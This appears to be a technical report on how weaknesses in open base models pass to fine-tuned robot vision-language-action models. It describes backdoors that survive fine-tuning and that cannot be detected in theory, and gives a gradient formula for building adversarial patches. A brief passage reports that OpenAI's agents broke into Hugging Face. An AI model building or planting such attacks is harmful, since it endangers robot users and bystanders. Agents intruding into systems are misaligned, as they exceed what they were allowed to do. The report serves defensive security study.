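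The same problem affects the trials on the real arm. Without a backdoor, the arm knocked over the right object in 46% of trials, covered an object with a towel in 24% and put one in a box in 18%, an average of 29.3%. With the trigger in view, the backdoored model averaged about 5%. This is a large drop of about 24 points, but a reader could easily take the attack success score of 79.8% to mean that the attack spoiled four-fifths of all trials.

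No maker would sell a robot that fails 70% of the time, so a commercial descendant would need far more training on the maker's own recordings. That training might change the inherited parts more, or it might leave them unchanged and improve mainly the action head. These experiments don't show which is more likely, and the difference matters a great deal for real products.

### Patches that carry over between VLAs

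Unlike Pang and colleagues, two other teams gave the attacker the weights of a public VLA. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, designed patches to push a model's visual features away from their normal values and draw its attention away from the objects in the task. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, observed that a VLA has to find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement. They made patches that the model mistakes for the arm, so it plans from the wrong place.

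Both teams made their patches using the original OpenVLA and real-world recordings from BridgeData V2, then tested them on other models in LIBERO. The table shows the success rates. For Fu and colleagues, these are averages calculated from the failure rates they published for each suite.

| Model tested | Relation to the original OpenVLA | No patch | With patch | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four OpenVLA models, one per suite | Descendants | 74.5% | 0.3% | Fu and colleagues |
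| OpenVLA-OFT, all suites together | Descendant | 98.3% | 40.3% | Lu and colleagues |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | Descendants | 97.0% | 61.5% | Lu and colleagues |
| UniVLA, one model per suite | Built from the same VLM | 95.0% | 26.5% | Fu and colleagues |
| CronusVLA, one model per suite | Different action head, several camera frames | 91.8% | 82.2% | Fu and colleagues |
| π0 | Different VLM, training and action head | 92.0% | 83.5% | Lu and colleagues |

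All the descendants of OpenVLA lost much of their ability, and so did UniVLA. CronusVLA and π0 each lost less than ten points. The two teams used different patches, so the results don't support a precise ranking of the models, but the gap between the top four rows and the bottom two is wide.

OpenVLA-OFT uses an improved fine-tuning recipe that raised success on LIBERO from 76.5% to 97.1%. It resisted Lu and colleagues' patches better than the ordinary descendants resisted Fu and colleagues' patches. This may be due to the recipe or to differences between the patches.

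Lu and colleagues also tested patches made on an OpenVLA descendant already fine-tuned on the Long suite. These patches cut the success rate of the OpenVLA-OFT version trained on all four suites from 98.25% to 5.75%, and that of the separately trained versions from 97% to 43.5%. Because the patches were made on a descendant, the result measures the weaknesses that descendants share with each other. Among the separately trained versions, the one trained on the Long suite did worst, succeeding 3% of the time, against 43% to 66% for the other three. Two makers who fine-tune the same base model on similar recordings may therefore have more faults in common with each other than either has with the base model.

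Lu and colleagues examined why patches carry over by comparing the internal visual features of the model used to make the patches with those of a target model. A single linear formula could predict about 65% of the variation in one model's features from the other's. A disturbance that shifts the first model's features in one direction will therefore tend to shift the second model's in a corresponding direction. The results for CronusVLA and π0 show that this tendency has limits.

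Larger patches also do more damage. In tests on the separately trained versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a patch that filled 3% of the image left a success rate of about 80%, while one that filled 10% left 21%. A printed patch fills less of the image when it is farther from the camera, so a poster across the room would be much less dangerous than a sticker on the workbench.

Lu and colleagues ran the only physical trials in the patch studies. A real robot attempted three tasks with a patch in the scene, with three repetitions, and failed every time. This shows that a printed patch can work outside simulation, but the trials are too few to estimate how often it would, and the researchers present them only as illustrations.

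### Weaknesses that need no common ancestor

Robots can share a weakness because they do the same job. Fu and colleagues placed a picture of a robot arm in the scene without optimising it to fool any model. OpenVLA's failure rate on the Spatial suite rose to 66.2%, compared with 26.8% with random noise and 16% with neither. UniVLA's failure rate on the Long suite rose from 7% to 15.8%. CronusVLA was hardly affected.

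If every VLA has to locate its own arm, a pattern that resembles an arm could confuse models that share no weights. This would also explain why Pang and colleagues found that an older type of patch, which attackers optimise to distort OpenVLA's movements, harmed π0.5 more than any patch from π0.5's own VLM did. Lu and colleagues noticed that such patches come out looking like a robot gripper.

This evidence is suggestive at best, since the picture of an arm had little effect on the more robust models. But it suggests that some correlated failures would remain even if every maker trained its own model from scratch, so blaming all correlated failures on open weights would exaggerate the risk they add.

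The effect of the arm picture could also occur by accident, because a second robot working nearby could put a real arm in the same part of the image. Fu and colleagues did not test that case.

### What decides whether a weakness survives?

Retrained descendants seem to keep a weakness of their base model only if fine-tuning leaves the affected parts of the model nearly unchanged and the action head reads those parts directly.

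The evidence for the first condition is fairly good. When Zhou and colleagues moved the backdoor from the parts of the model that fine-tuning changes most to the parts it changes least, attack success after fine-tuning rose from 10.8% to 95.3%. The patch results also support this, since the patch did the most damage to models that stayed close to the one it was made on.

The evidence for the second condition comes largely from π0 and π0.5, which differ from OpenVLA in many other ways. INFUSE also scored 85.9% on π0.5, so a flow-matching head does not protect against every attack. The head may smooth out the effect of a patch made on another model, which disturbs π0.5 only to the extent that the two models are alike. But an attacker who plants a backdoor trains the model to respond to the trigger, and the head passes that response on like any other.

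The two results for π0.5 also concern different stages of training. Physical Intelligence changed PaliGemma heavily when it built π0.5, and PaliGemma's flaws seem to have lost most of their effect as a result. A customer who adapts π0.5 to a few tasks changes it much less. A robot maker could therefore be fairly safe from PaliGemma's flaws but fully exposed to a flaw that first appeared in π0.5.

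Retraining removes some weaknesses, as the older backdoor shows, but a maker can't rely on it or easily tell whether it has worked. The OpenVLA models with a surviving INFUSE backdoor completed 95.0% of their tasks when the trigger was absent, against 96.4% for clean models. An acceptance test that didn't include the trigger, a particular mug, would pass both. Fine-tuning more of the model would probably help, although it needs much more graphics memory than LoRA.

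None of the four teams tested GR00T or SmolVLA. In NVIDIA's guide for GR00T, the language model stays frozen during fine-tuning, which should make retrained versions more likely to keep its weaknesses, but these experiments didn't measure that. The teams tested only visual inputs, and Li and colleagues point out that a VLA built on an open language model also inherits that model's weaknesses to manipulated wording.

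### Robots with secret weights

The results suggest that a maker gains little protection from keeping its descendant private if the base model is public. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the OpenVLA model fine-tuned for the Spatial suite failed in every trial, whether they made the patch using that model or only the original OpenVLA. Having the descendant's weights therefore gave the attacker no advantage in these tests.

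Keeping the whole VLA private helps more. The attacker then has only the public VLM that the VLA was built on, which is the case Pang and colleagues studied. OpenVLA still completed a third of its tasks under their patches, and π0.5 completed almost all of them. This protection is partial, and it comes more from differences between the models than from secrecy. UniVLA's success rate fell by half even though the researchers made the patches without any VLA's weights.

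A hosted or licensed model can therefore inherit weaknesses, as an open one can, if its developer started from a public VLM. Pang and colleagues add that the danger shrinks if attackers don't know which VLM the developer used. Their test supports this, since patches made on PaliGemma harmed OpenVLA no more than random noise did. Makers who build on the four open families can't hide which VLM their models came from, because the developers of those families have named the VLMs they used.

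## Does retraining make descendants' everyday mistakes less alike?

Most robot failures happen without an attacker, for example when a camera slips on its mount or a bottle stands somewhere it never stood in the training recordings. No one seems to have published how often two descendants of one base model fail on the same ordinary scenes. The nearest evidence suggests that retraining can make descendants' mistakes less alike if makers use different recordings, cameras or action heads. It also suggests that even models with no common base share many mistakes.

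### Why success rates can't show overlap

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open VLAs on 10,030 altered versions of LIBERO's simulated tasks. The alterations moved the camera or the objects, changed the robot arm's starting position, reworded the instruction, changed the lighting or background, or degraded the image. One of the ten models, RIPT-VLA, is a descendant of another, OpenVLA-OFT, produced by further training through trial and error. OpenVLA-OFT completed 69.6% of the altered tasks and RIPT-VLA completed 68.4%.

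These rates would be the same whether the two models failed on the same tasks or on different ones. The table shows 100 trials in which each of two models fails 30 times. In each cell, the first number applies if their failures are independent, and the second if they always fail together.

| | Model B succeeds | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model A succeeds | 49 or 70 | 21 or 0 |
| Model A fails | 21 or 0 | 9 or 30 |

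Each model succeeds 70 times in both cases, but the two fail together 9 times in one case and 30 times in the other. They would never fail together if each failed only where the other succeeded.

Only one type of change made OpenVLA-OFT and RIPT-VLA fail often enough to guarantee that they failed some of the same tasks. When the arm started in a different position, OpenVLA-OFT failed 68.1% of the tasks and RIPT-VLA 68.8%, so both must have failed on at least 36.9%.

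The same types of change are also hard for both models, which raises their overlap even if nothing else connects them. If their failures were independent within each type, they would fail together on about 13.3% of all tasks, compared with 9.6% if their failures were independent overall. The same calculation for OpenVLA-OFT and π0, which come from different families, gives 19.5% and 14.1%. Joint failures rise by a factor of about 1.4 for both pairs, so the increase comes from the difficulty of the tasks and not from common descent.

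A direct test would run both models several times on the same scenes, because a VLA can fail a scene once and complete it on the next attempt. Researchers would need to know how consistently each model fails the same scenes across its own runs before they could judge how much its failures overlap with a relative's.

### Studies that came close

Fei and colleagues recorded which of four models solved each task, then graded the tasks by how many models succeeded. OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA were built from the Prismatic VLM, while π0 and π0-FAST started from PaliGemma. The records could show whether models with the same VLM fail together more often, but the published grades don't identify which models failed. The researchers had also removed tasks that all or most models solved, which makes joint failure look more common than it was.

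Ren, Yi and Sun (*RouterVLA*, 2026) used a larger set of results: 28 VLAs on 398 altered LIBERO tasks, with four runs of each. About 22% of the possible results are missing, partly because some models crashed or didn't fit the task. To help a robotics team choose a model for each task, they counted the failures that a new model would cover for a team that already had twelve.

In 472 test runs, π0.5 succeeded 70 times where all twelve original models had failed, and OpenVLA-OFT did so 42 times. The twelve included OpenVLA and a LoRA version of it, so OpenVLA-OFT avoided some of the failures of its parent and its sibling. But it was also much better overall, with a success rate of 32.3% compared with 6.2% and 7.8% for those two. The result shows that retraining can remove many failures, but not whether two equally good descendants would keep the same ones.

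Some of the other models hardly overlapped because each had learned a different job. One version of MergeVLA succeeded in 61.3% of runs on the Object suite and none elsewhere, while another succeeded in 56.9% on the Spatial suite and none elsewhere. Two companies that use one base model for different jobs might see a similar separation, but job differences would not separate the models of two companies that both make laundry robots.

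### Sharing data and sharing a model

The most direct experiments on shared components come from outside robotics. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, asked whether decision-makers who use similar software fail the same people, such as a job applicant whom every employer rejects. Kleinberg and Raghavan had already analysed the theory of many decision-makers relying on one algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues measured the overlap with a ratio:

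H = (share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (product of the systems' failure rates)

An H of 1 means joint failures are as common as they would be if the systems failed independently. In the table above, H is 1 for the first set of numbers and about 3.3 for the second.

The first experiment tested the effect of shared training data, using credit and census records. Each model predicted something different about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The models either all trained on the same records or each trained on a separate sample from the same source. Error rates were almost identical, but models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often. There were exceptions, and the results converged as the datasets grew.

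The results for shared base models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues compared three ways of building models to predict whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace: training from scratch, fitting a simple classifier to the unchanged features of CLIP, an image model (linear probing), and fine-tuning all of CLIP. Failures overlapped most among the models trained from scratch, less among the probed models, and least among the fully fine-tuned ones. If a shared base made failures more alike, the models trained from scratch should have overlapped least.

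The researchers suggest that the models trained from scratch picked up the same quirks from the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's earlier training on a much larger collection kept the others from doing so. If that is right, robot makers that each train a small model from scratch on the same public recordings could end up with models that share more mistakes than if they had all fine-tuned one large base model.

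In the text experiments, the researchers adapted the language model RoBERTa to four classification tasks. Probing again gave the most similar failures. Full fine-tuning and BitFit, a method that changes only a small set of offset parameters, gave roughly equal results, even though BitFit leaves 99.92% of the parameters unchanged. The number of parameters that two descendants share may therefore be a poor guide to how alike their mistakes are, including for LoRA, which also keeps the original parameters fixed. This evidence is weaker than the image results because the four text datasets had no people in common, and the researchers could compare failures only by gender group. None of these models controlled a robot, and each did a different task.

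### Mistakes that unrelated models share

Later studies of language models found that even models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

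In the larger set, a shared architecture added about 8 percentage points to agreement and a shared developer about 7. Both effects are small compared with the 29-point gap between the average pair's agreement and chance. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different developers. Some pairs made nearly identical errors. For example, a Llama vision model and a related text-only model gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, so these figures describe how similar the errors were, not how often both models got the same question wrong.

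In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) directly measured how much the errors of 17 VLMs from eight families overlap. On about 20,000 questions about photographs, the average correlation between two models' scores was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Two models that each get 20% of questions wrong would both be wrong on 4% of questions if their errors were independent, about 12.5% at a correlation of 0.53, and about 14.7% at 0.67. Most of the overlap therefore exists even between models from different families, and sharing a family adds about two percentage points.

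These models include a SmolVLM model and two sizes of Qwen3-VL, which are related to the VLMs inside the robot models SmolVLA and GR00T N1.7. The study's Qwen2.5-VL family also includes three fine-tuned descendants, but Bugaud's averages combine them with unmodified models of other sizes. The paper is a preprint by a single author.

The errors of models from competing companies can be at least as closely correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. The paper suggests that overlapping training data and similar training methods and architectures may all contribute.

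If VLAs behave the same way, robots from different families would already share many everyday mistakes. A common base model would add to that overlap but would not be its main cause.

### Which robot failures persist?

Fei and colleagues' results show how the same changes affect models from two VLM families. The table gives task success rates for six of their ten models. All six succeeded in 85% to 98% of the unaltered tasks.

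| Model | VLM | Camera moved | Different arm position | Instruction reworded | Lighting changed | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Prismatic | 56.4% | 31.9% | 79.5% | 88.7% | 74.2% |
| RIPT-VLA | Prismatic | 55.2% | 31.2% | 77.6% | 88.4% | 74.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | Prismatic | 10.4% | 38.7% | 70.5% | 76.8% | 69.9% |
| UniVLA | Prismatic | 1.8% | 46.2% | 69.6% | 69.0% | 31.9% |
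| π0 | PaliGemma | 13.8% | 6.0% | 58.8% | 85.0% | 68.9% |
| π0-FAST | PaliGemma | 65.1% | 21.6% | 61.0% | 73.2% | 68.8% |

Changing the arm's starting position cut every model's success rate to below half, so both families share this weakness. Sensitivity to the camera varies within families. π0 and π0-FAST start from the same VLM but represent movements differently, and their scores are 51 points apart. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 46 points. A maker's choice of cameras and action head can therefore greatly change its robot's everyday weaknesses, even if the base model stays the same.

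Image noise gives a similar result. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, compared OpenVLA-OFT and RD-VLA, which both have Prismatic backbones. RD-VLA differs in that it refines its plan in repeated internal steps. Under the same heavy noise, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 89.0% of the time and RD-VLA 14.8%. A third model, built on PaliGemma, reached 92.7%, much closer to OpenVLA-OFT despite the different backbone. The models also differ in size, so the repeated steps may not explain the whole gap.

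The fairly good results for reworded instructions are misleading. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the models usually did the original task anyway, so success fell almost to zero. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports a related fault, in which VLAs given an altered instruction often carried out another task from their training recordings. Speed and force limits don't catch a robot doing the wrong task.

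Fine-tuning may cause this fault, not just fail to remove it. All the models in these benchmarks learned from the same LIBERO recordings, which contain few tasks, and a model can do well on them by memorising which movement goes with which scene. Models trained on each maker's own recordings might memorise different things, so LIBERO results could overstate how alike commercial descendants are.

Newer models handle many of these changes better. *StarVLA-α* (2026) reports good results on LIBERO-Plus without robustness training and credits a strong VLM, which suggests that a good base model can pass on resilience as well as faults. *StellaVLA* (2026), which gives its model a structured demonstration of the task to follow, averaged 85.1%. It beat an earlier model by 23.5 points when the camera moved, but by only 0.1 points when the object layout changed.

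Camera problems also remain. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tested nine VLAs on LIBERO's tasks, changing only the robot's hardware setup. All nine succeeded in 93% to 98% of the standard trials. For the eight tested on all four suites, average success fell to 76.7% under moderate changes and 50.9% under the most severe. Changes in camera placement lowered success the most. Training for visual robustness didn't help with calibration or timing faults, so a maker could fix one source of site drift but not another.

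Robots that fail the same task may fail in different ways. In *FailureSpot* (2026), π0 often repeated an unsuccessful grasp, π0-FAST more often swung its arm excessively, and OpenVLA frequently stalled. These differences matter more to a bystander than the success rate does, because a stalled arm is usually less dangerous than a swinging one. Other faults were widespread in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which tested models on a low-cost robot arm. Unstable grasps and repeated movements persisted in the VLAs and were also very common in ACT, which is not a VLA. A shared base model can't explain faults that ACT has too, so the arm or the tasks may be responsible.

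### How deeply do makers retrain?

Hardware is one limit on retraining. Physical Intelligence's openpi repository lists 8 gigabytes of graphics memory to run a model, and LoRA needs about a third as much memory as full fine-tuning. A high-end desktop card with 24 gigabytes is enough for LoRA, but full fine-tuning needs a data-centre card or several smaller ones. A small company will usually find it cheaper to leave the original parameters unchanged.

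With only a few hundred recordings, as in NVIDIA's apple example, a maker that retrains every parameter risks teaching the model to memorise them. Retraining more of the model also doesn't guarantee better behaviour. All the fine-tuning recipes for π0.5 in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* train the visual encoder, but the paper still reports robots falling back on familiar tasks.

In a larger effort, Fei and colleagues collected more than 20,000 successful recordings with varied cameras, lighting, objects, backgrounds, wording and image noise, then fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT for 100,000 steps on eight data-centre cards. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Success with a different arm position, which the new recordings didn't vary, rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The camera test favoured the method, because its angles were only 5 degrees away from those in the new recordings.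 The results still suggest that fine-tuning mostly fixes the faults its recordings cover. If two makers leave the same gap in their data, both may keep the fault.

Lighter training may not create dependable differences between models. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) examined whether models that respond to written prompts develop different strengths after further training. After light training, much of the apparent difference came from random variation between runs. Stronger training on different datasets produced real specialisation. This fits Bommasani and colleagues' results for linear probing, though their BitFit result suggests that even a small change to the parameters can sometimes be enough to create differences.

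Two makers that lightly fine-tune the same base model will therefore probably keep many of the same everyday weaknesses, but nobody yet knows how many. The INFUSE experiments also suggest this, though heavier retraining, like that used for π0.5, may change more.

Shared data-collection tools can also make different makers' training data more alike. In its guide, NVIDIA warns developers to choose a balance controller before recording data, because different controllers produce different training data for the same motion. Recordings made with the guide's ready-made controller will therefore resemble each other before fine-tuning starts.

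## What can a robot maker find by inspecting open weights?

Robots built on a lightly fine-tuned base model will probably inherit some of its faults, so it matters whether makers can find those faults before selling the robots. With the weights, makers can run checks that are impossible on a hosted model. But the studies of VLAs' inner workings described below explain and adjust behaviour without locating a specific dangerous fault, and some backdoors could in theory escape any inspection.

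What a maker can check depends on how much the developer has released.

| Check | Hosted model | Weights | Weights, training data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the robot on test scenes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calculate which inputs cause the worst errors | Only by trial and error | Yes | Yes |
| Read and adjust the model's internal values | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat a test on exactly the same model | Only if the provider keeps that version | Yes | Yes |
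| Look for gaps or tampering in the base model's training data | No | No | Yes |
| Retrain the base model without suspect recordings | No | No | Yes, at great cost |

Of the four families, OpenVLA comes closest to the last column. Weights are a poor substitute for data because they don't reveal what was missing from the training data. A maker with the recordings can count how many include a person's hand near the gripper, but a maker with only the weights has to think of that scene and test the model on it.

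### Test scenes and frozen versions

Any maker can run its robot on many scenes and count the failures, whatever access it has to the model, but finding rare faults takes a great many trials. If a robot completes n independent trials without a dangerous movement, the maker can be 95% confident only that the true rate of such movements is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without one. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a robot making 1,000 picks a day would still make a dangerous movement about every ten days. The 3/n bound also assumes that the test scenes resemble the real ones.

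A maker with open weights can keep a copy of the model that never changes, which helps it test updates. Suppose it wants to know whether a software update has lowered its robot's success rate from 95% to 93%. If it ran separate random trials, it would need about 2,200 of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With both versions on its own computers, it can run them on identical simulated scenes and compare the results scene by scene. It can also fix the starting noise of a flow-matching action head, so that any remaining difference comes almost entirely from the update. A maker that uses a hosted model may find that its old test results describe a version its robot no longer uses.

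### Searching for the worst input

Weights also let a maker calculate errors instead of waiting for them. The maker first chooses a number E that measures how wrong the robot's movement is, such as its distance from the correct path. Software then works out the gradient of E, which gives the effect on E of a tiny change in each pixel. To build a patch p, it repeats a small step many times:

p ← p + η ∇E(p)

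Here η is the size of the step and ∇E(p) is the gradient. Each step changes the patch in the direction that makes the error grow fastest. The adversarial patches described earlier were optimised on public models in much this way. A maker can use the same method to attack its own descendant before an outsider does, then add the patterns it finds to the training data.

A customer of a hosted model can't compute the model's gradients. It could estimate them by changing one pixel value at a time and watching the output, but a patch covering 5% of a 224-by-224 colour image has about 7,500 values, so each step of the search would take about 7,500 requests. More efficient methods need fewer requests, but still far more than one. If the provider has named the VLM it started from, the customer could also search that VLM for patches that may work on the hosted model.

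A search that finds nothing doesn't prove the model is safe, because a search with a different starting point or measure of error might have found something. Attackers can run the same search and need only one pattern that works, while the maker has to deal with all of them.

The same dispute in cybersecurity flared up after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), an alliance announced by NVIDIA argues that defenders need models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves. Hugging Face had to use an open model on its own servers because hosted models refused to analyse the attack logs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that open access may well favour attackers where attacking is much easier than defending. Patches on VLAs look like such a case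 until someone demonstrates a reliable defence.

### Reading the model's internal values

Researchers can also record the numbers inside a network while it runs and try to work out what they stand for, a field known as mechanistic interpretability. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, applied it to OpenVLA and two versions of π0. They looked at the feed-forward block in each layer, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

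output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ

The vectors w are part of the model's weights, while the activations a change with each image and instruction. Each vector raises the probability of certain tokens (words, parts of words or movement codes). The researchers listed the 30 tokens whose probability each vector raised most, and counted the vector as meaningful if at least four of them shared a pattern. One vector in PaliGemma, the VLM behind π0, raised the probability of words for computer mice and keyboards.

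Researchers examined ten randomly chosen vectors from each of the 18 layers of both PaliGemma and π0. Meaningful patterns were about equally common in the two models, so training on robot data had left much of PaliGemma's organisation in place. They then compared π0-FAST with a descendant fine-tuned on DROID, a large collection of robot recordings. Almost all the most significant changes were in the movement tokens. Common words from the DROID instructions became only 1.2 times as frequent among the tokens that the vectors favoured. This fits the INFUSE results on which parts of a model fine-tuning changes.

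To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Häon and colleagues picked groups of them with related meanings, such as "slow" or "up", and held their activations at a fixed value while the model ran. They ran the test in simulation on an OpenVLA model fine-tuned for LIBERO's Long suite, with ten runs of each of ten tasks per setting. The gripper's displacement was 27.7% larger on average with "fast" vectors activated than with "slow" ones. Depending on the settings, the increase ranged from almost nothing to 149%.

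They also fine-tuned π0-FAST with LoRA for a real UR5 robot arm, using 75 recordings of it putting a toy penguin in a basket and 120 of it putting a toy seal on a plate. Over ten runs each, the "low" vectors produced the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors the slowest movements. The "high" and "fast" vectors had little effect, as did random vectors. Adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had a weaker effect than the vectors did. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unadjusted model's commands while the software recorded what the adjusted versions would have done, so the test did not show the arm itself slowing down.

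The experiment gives a maker a way to adjust a robot's speed or height without retraining, but it is less useful for finding faults. Häon and colleagues warn that one group of vectors can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", a difference that matters for the safety of anyone near the arm. They also found that a vector's meaning can shift between models and tasks, and they don't fully understand how fine-tuning affects the method. A maker therefore couldn't simply apply someone else's audit of the base model to its own fine-tuned version.

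Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, moved closer to a safety tool. They trained simple linear formulas, called observers, to estimate the robot's state and movements from the internal values of four VLAs. An observer has the form e = v·h + c, where h is the list of internal values, and v and c are numbers learned from examples. If the estimate e falls outside a permitted range, a controller makes the smallest change to h that brings it back. For a linear observer and a limit L, that change is easy to calculate:

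h′ = h + (L − e) v / ‖v‖²

In simulation and on a real arm, π0.5 stayed within the limits better with this controller and still performed its tasks as well. The controller added about 1% to computing time. But it acts on an estimate, so the robot can still break a limit if the estimate is wrong. A conventional controller that measures the joints directly is a safer way to limit speed. Observers might be more useful for things that joint sensors can't measure, such as which object the robot is about to grasp.

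A newer paper, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), examines the action heads of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, current versions of two of the four families. It uses activation patching, in which researchers copy internal values from a run with one instruction into a run with another and check whether the movement changes. This could show where in the model the instruction stops affecting the movement. Fei and colleagues could observe this fault only from outside, when robots carried on with the original task after the instruction changed.

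Inspection tools can give misleading results. The same paper describes work by Grant and colleagues on five VLAs, which found that averaging internal values across all positions in the input destroyed information the models needed for movement. The averaged values still scored well on the usual measure of quality, so a maker relying on that measure could have missed the problem.

A maker could also compare its model directly with the base model it came from. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) describes VLA-Trace, a method that follows π0.5 and OpenVLA across saved stages of training. Such a comparison requires the weights from each stage.

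### Retraining for safety

A maker with the weights can add the term for injury or damage that imitation training lacks. SafeVLA (2025) does this through reinforcement learning with safety constraints. Methods of this kind usually maximise

expected task reward − λ × (expected safety cost − d)

where the safety cost is a score for unsafe events, d is the permitted average, and λ is a penalty that rises while the average is too high. Because the formula limits an average, a model can satisfy it with many harmless runs and an occasional bad one. *VLSA* (2025) objects that such training makes safety a "soft objective", which leaves the robot's behaviour dependent on a model's probabilistic output. It proposes adding explicit limits while the model runs instead, which requires no retraining.

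*ShieldVLA* (2026) also retrains the model, but with a different goal. It trains a second network to estimate, from camera images, whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. While it can, training rewards progress on the task. When the robot is close to losing that ability, training rewards getting back to safety. Across five benchmarks of navigation and manipulation, the method reduced the safety cost by 57% on average and raised the task success rate by 0.13 over SafeVLA's.

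These figures are evidence that retraining can reduce unsafe behaviour as well as failed tasks, though the safety cost is a benchmark score, not a count of injuries. ShieldVLA also uses a VLM to score safety against a written rubric, so people don't have to label every moment by hand. If many makers used the same VLM for this, their robots could all inherit its blind spots. A hosted provider could retrain its model in the same way, but its customers could check the result only by running test scenes.

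### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are impossible to detect in any reasonable time. In their scenario, a client pays a dishonest company to train a classifier, such as one that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any input very slightly to get the output it wants. Without the key, the client can't tell the classifier from one trained honestly. They proved two versions of this result, which give a robot maker very different reasons to worry.

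The first version works for any model but hides the backdoor only from someone who can send inputs and see outputs. It uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks its input for a hidden valid signature and, if there is one, produces the output the attacker wants. Random test inputs will practically never contain a valid signature, so behavioural testing won't find the backdoor however long it continues. Someone who reads the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures, and the proof doesn't rule this out.

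The second version holds even against someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the proper training procedure on the proper data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure starts from. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, including some about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Even a maker with everything in the last column of the table couldn't detect such a backdoor. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer, and the proof doesn't extend to VLAs, which are much deeper. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) applies the same strict definition to networks whose developer has scrambled their inner workings.

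The theorem rules out any general guarantee that a model that passes inspection has no backdoor. However, neither result means that every real backdoor is undetectable. INFUSE survived the simple repairs that Zhou and colleagues tried, but it comes with no proof that it can't be detected.

Goldwasser and colleagues also considered ways to disarm a backdoor without finding it. Further training may not work, because they showed how to make the signature-based backdoor persist through it. Adding random noise to the input can work if the client knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are, but an attacker who knows about the noise can plan around it. The remaining option is to verify the training itself, for instance by having someone else supply the random numbers. For a robot model, the developer would have to arrange that before release.

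### Who does the inspecting?

The interpretability studies described here examined public base models, or versions the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, not the models in robots on sale. Makers may well do similar work privately. Makers who use openpi's code accept an Apache licence that offers it without warranty and makes them responsible for deciding whether it suits their purpose.

Each maker also has a reason to leave the audit of a shared base model to others, since all of them benefit from the result whoever pays for it. But one published audit would be enough to warn every maker using that model. A university group can audit π0.5 without asking Physical Intelligence, whereas with a hosted model it would have to ask the provider.

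In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) agree that open weights allow more research and testing, but argue that developers also need to be open about their methods and evaluations. Writing mainly about language models, they say that model cards often omit basic facts, such as how much training data the developer filtered out. They add that many people tend to work on an open model, which gives a dishonest contributor more chances to insert a backdoor and makes it harder to establish who is responsible. Models derived from robot models have the same problem, and some have blank descriptions on Hugging Face.

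Li and colleagues describe safety research on VLA models as scattered across robot learning, adversarial machine learning, AI alignment and autonomous systems, with little exchange between these fields. They also say that safety benchmarks lag behind the models' abilities.

### Is the downloaded file the right one?

An inspection is of little use if the file on the robot differs from the one that the maker or an outside researcher examined. The standard check is a checksum, a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing even one parameter produces a completely different code, so a maker can calculate the checksum of its copy and compare it with the one the developer published. But if an intruder can change both the file and the published checksum, the two will still match. A digital signature lets the maker detect this change, as long as the developer keeps its secret key somewhere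 else. Neither check can reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the developer signed it.

Some older file formats for weights can run a program as soon as someone opens the file, while safer ones, such as safetensors, hold only the numbers and their labels. But a model repository often includes code as well as weights, as OpenVLA's does. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes software vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in Hugging Face's loading software that lets a malicious repository save a Python file on a user's computer even if the user declines to trust the repository. The software may later run that file when the user loads a model they do trust.

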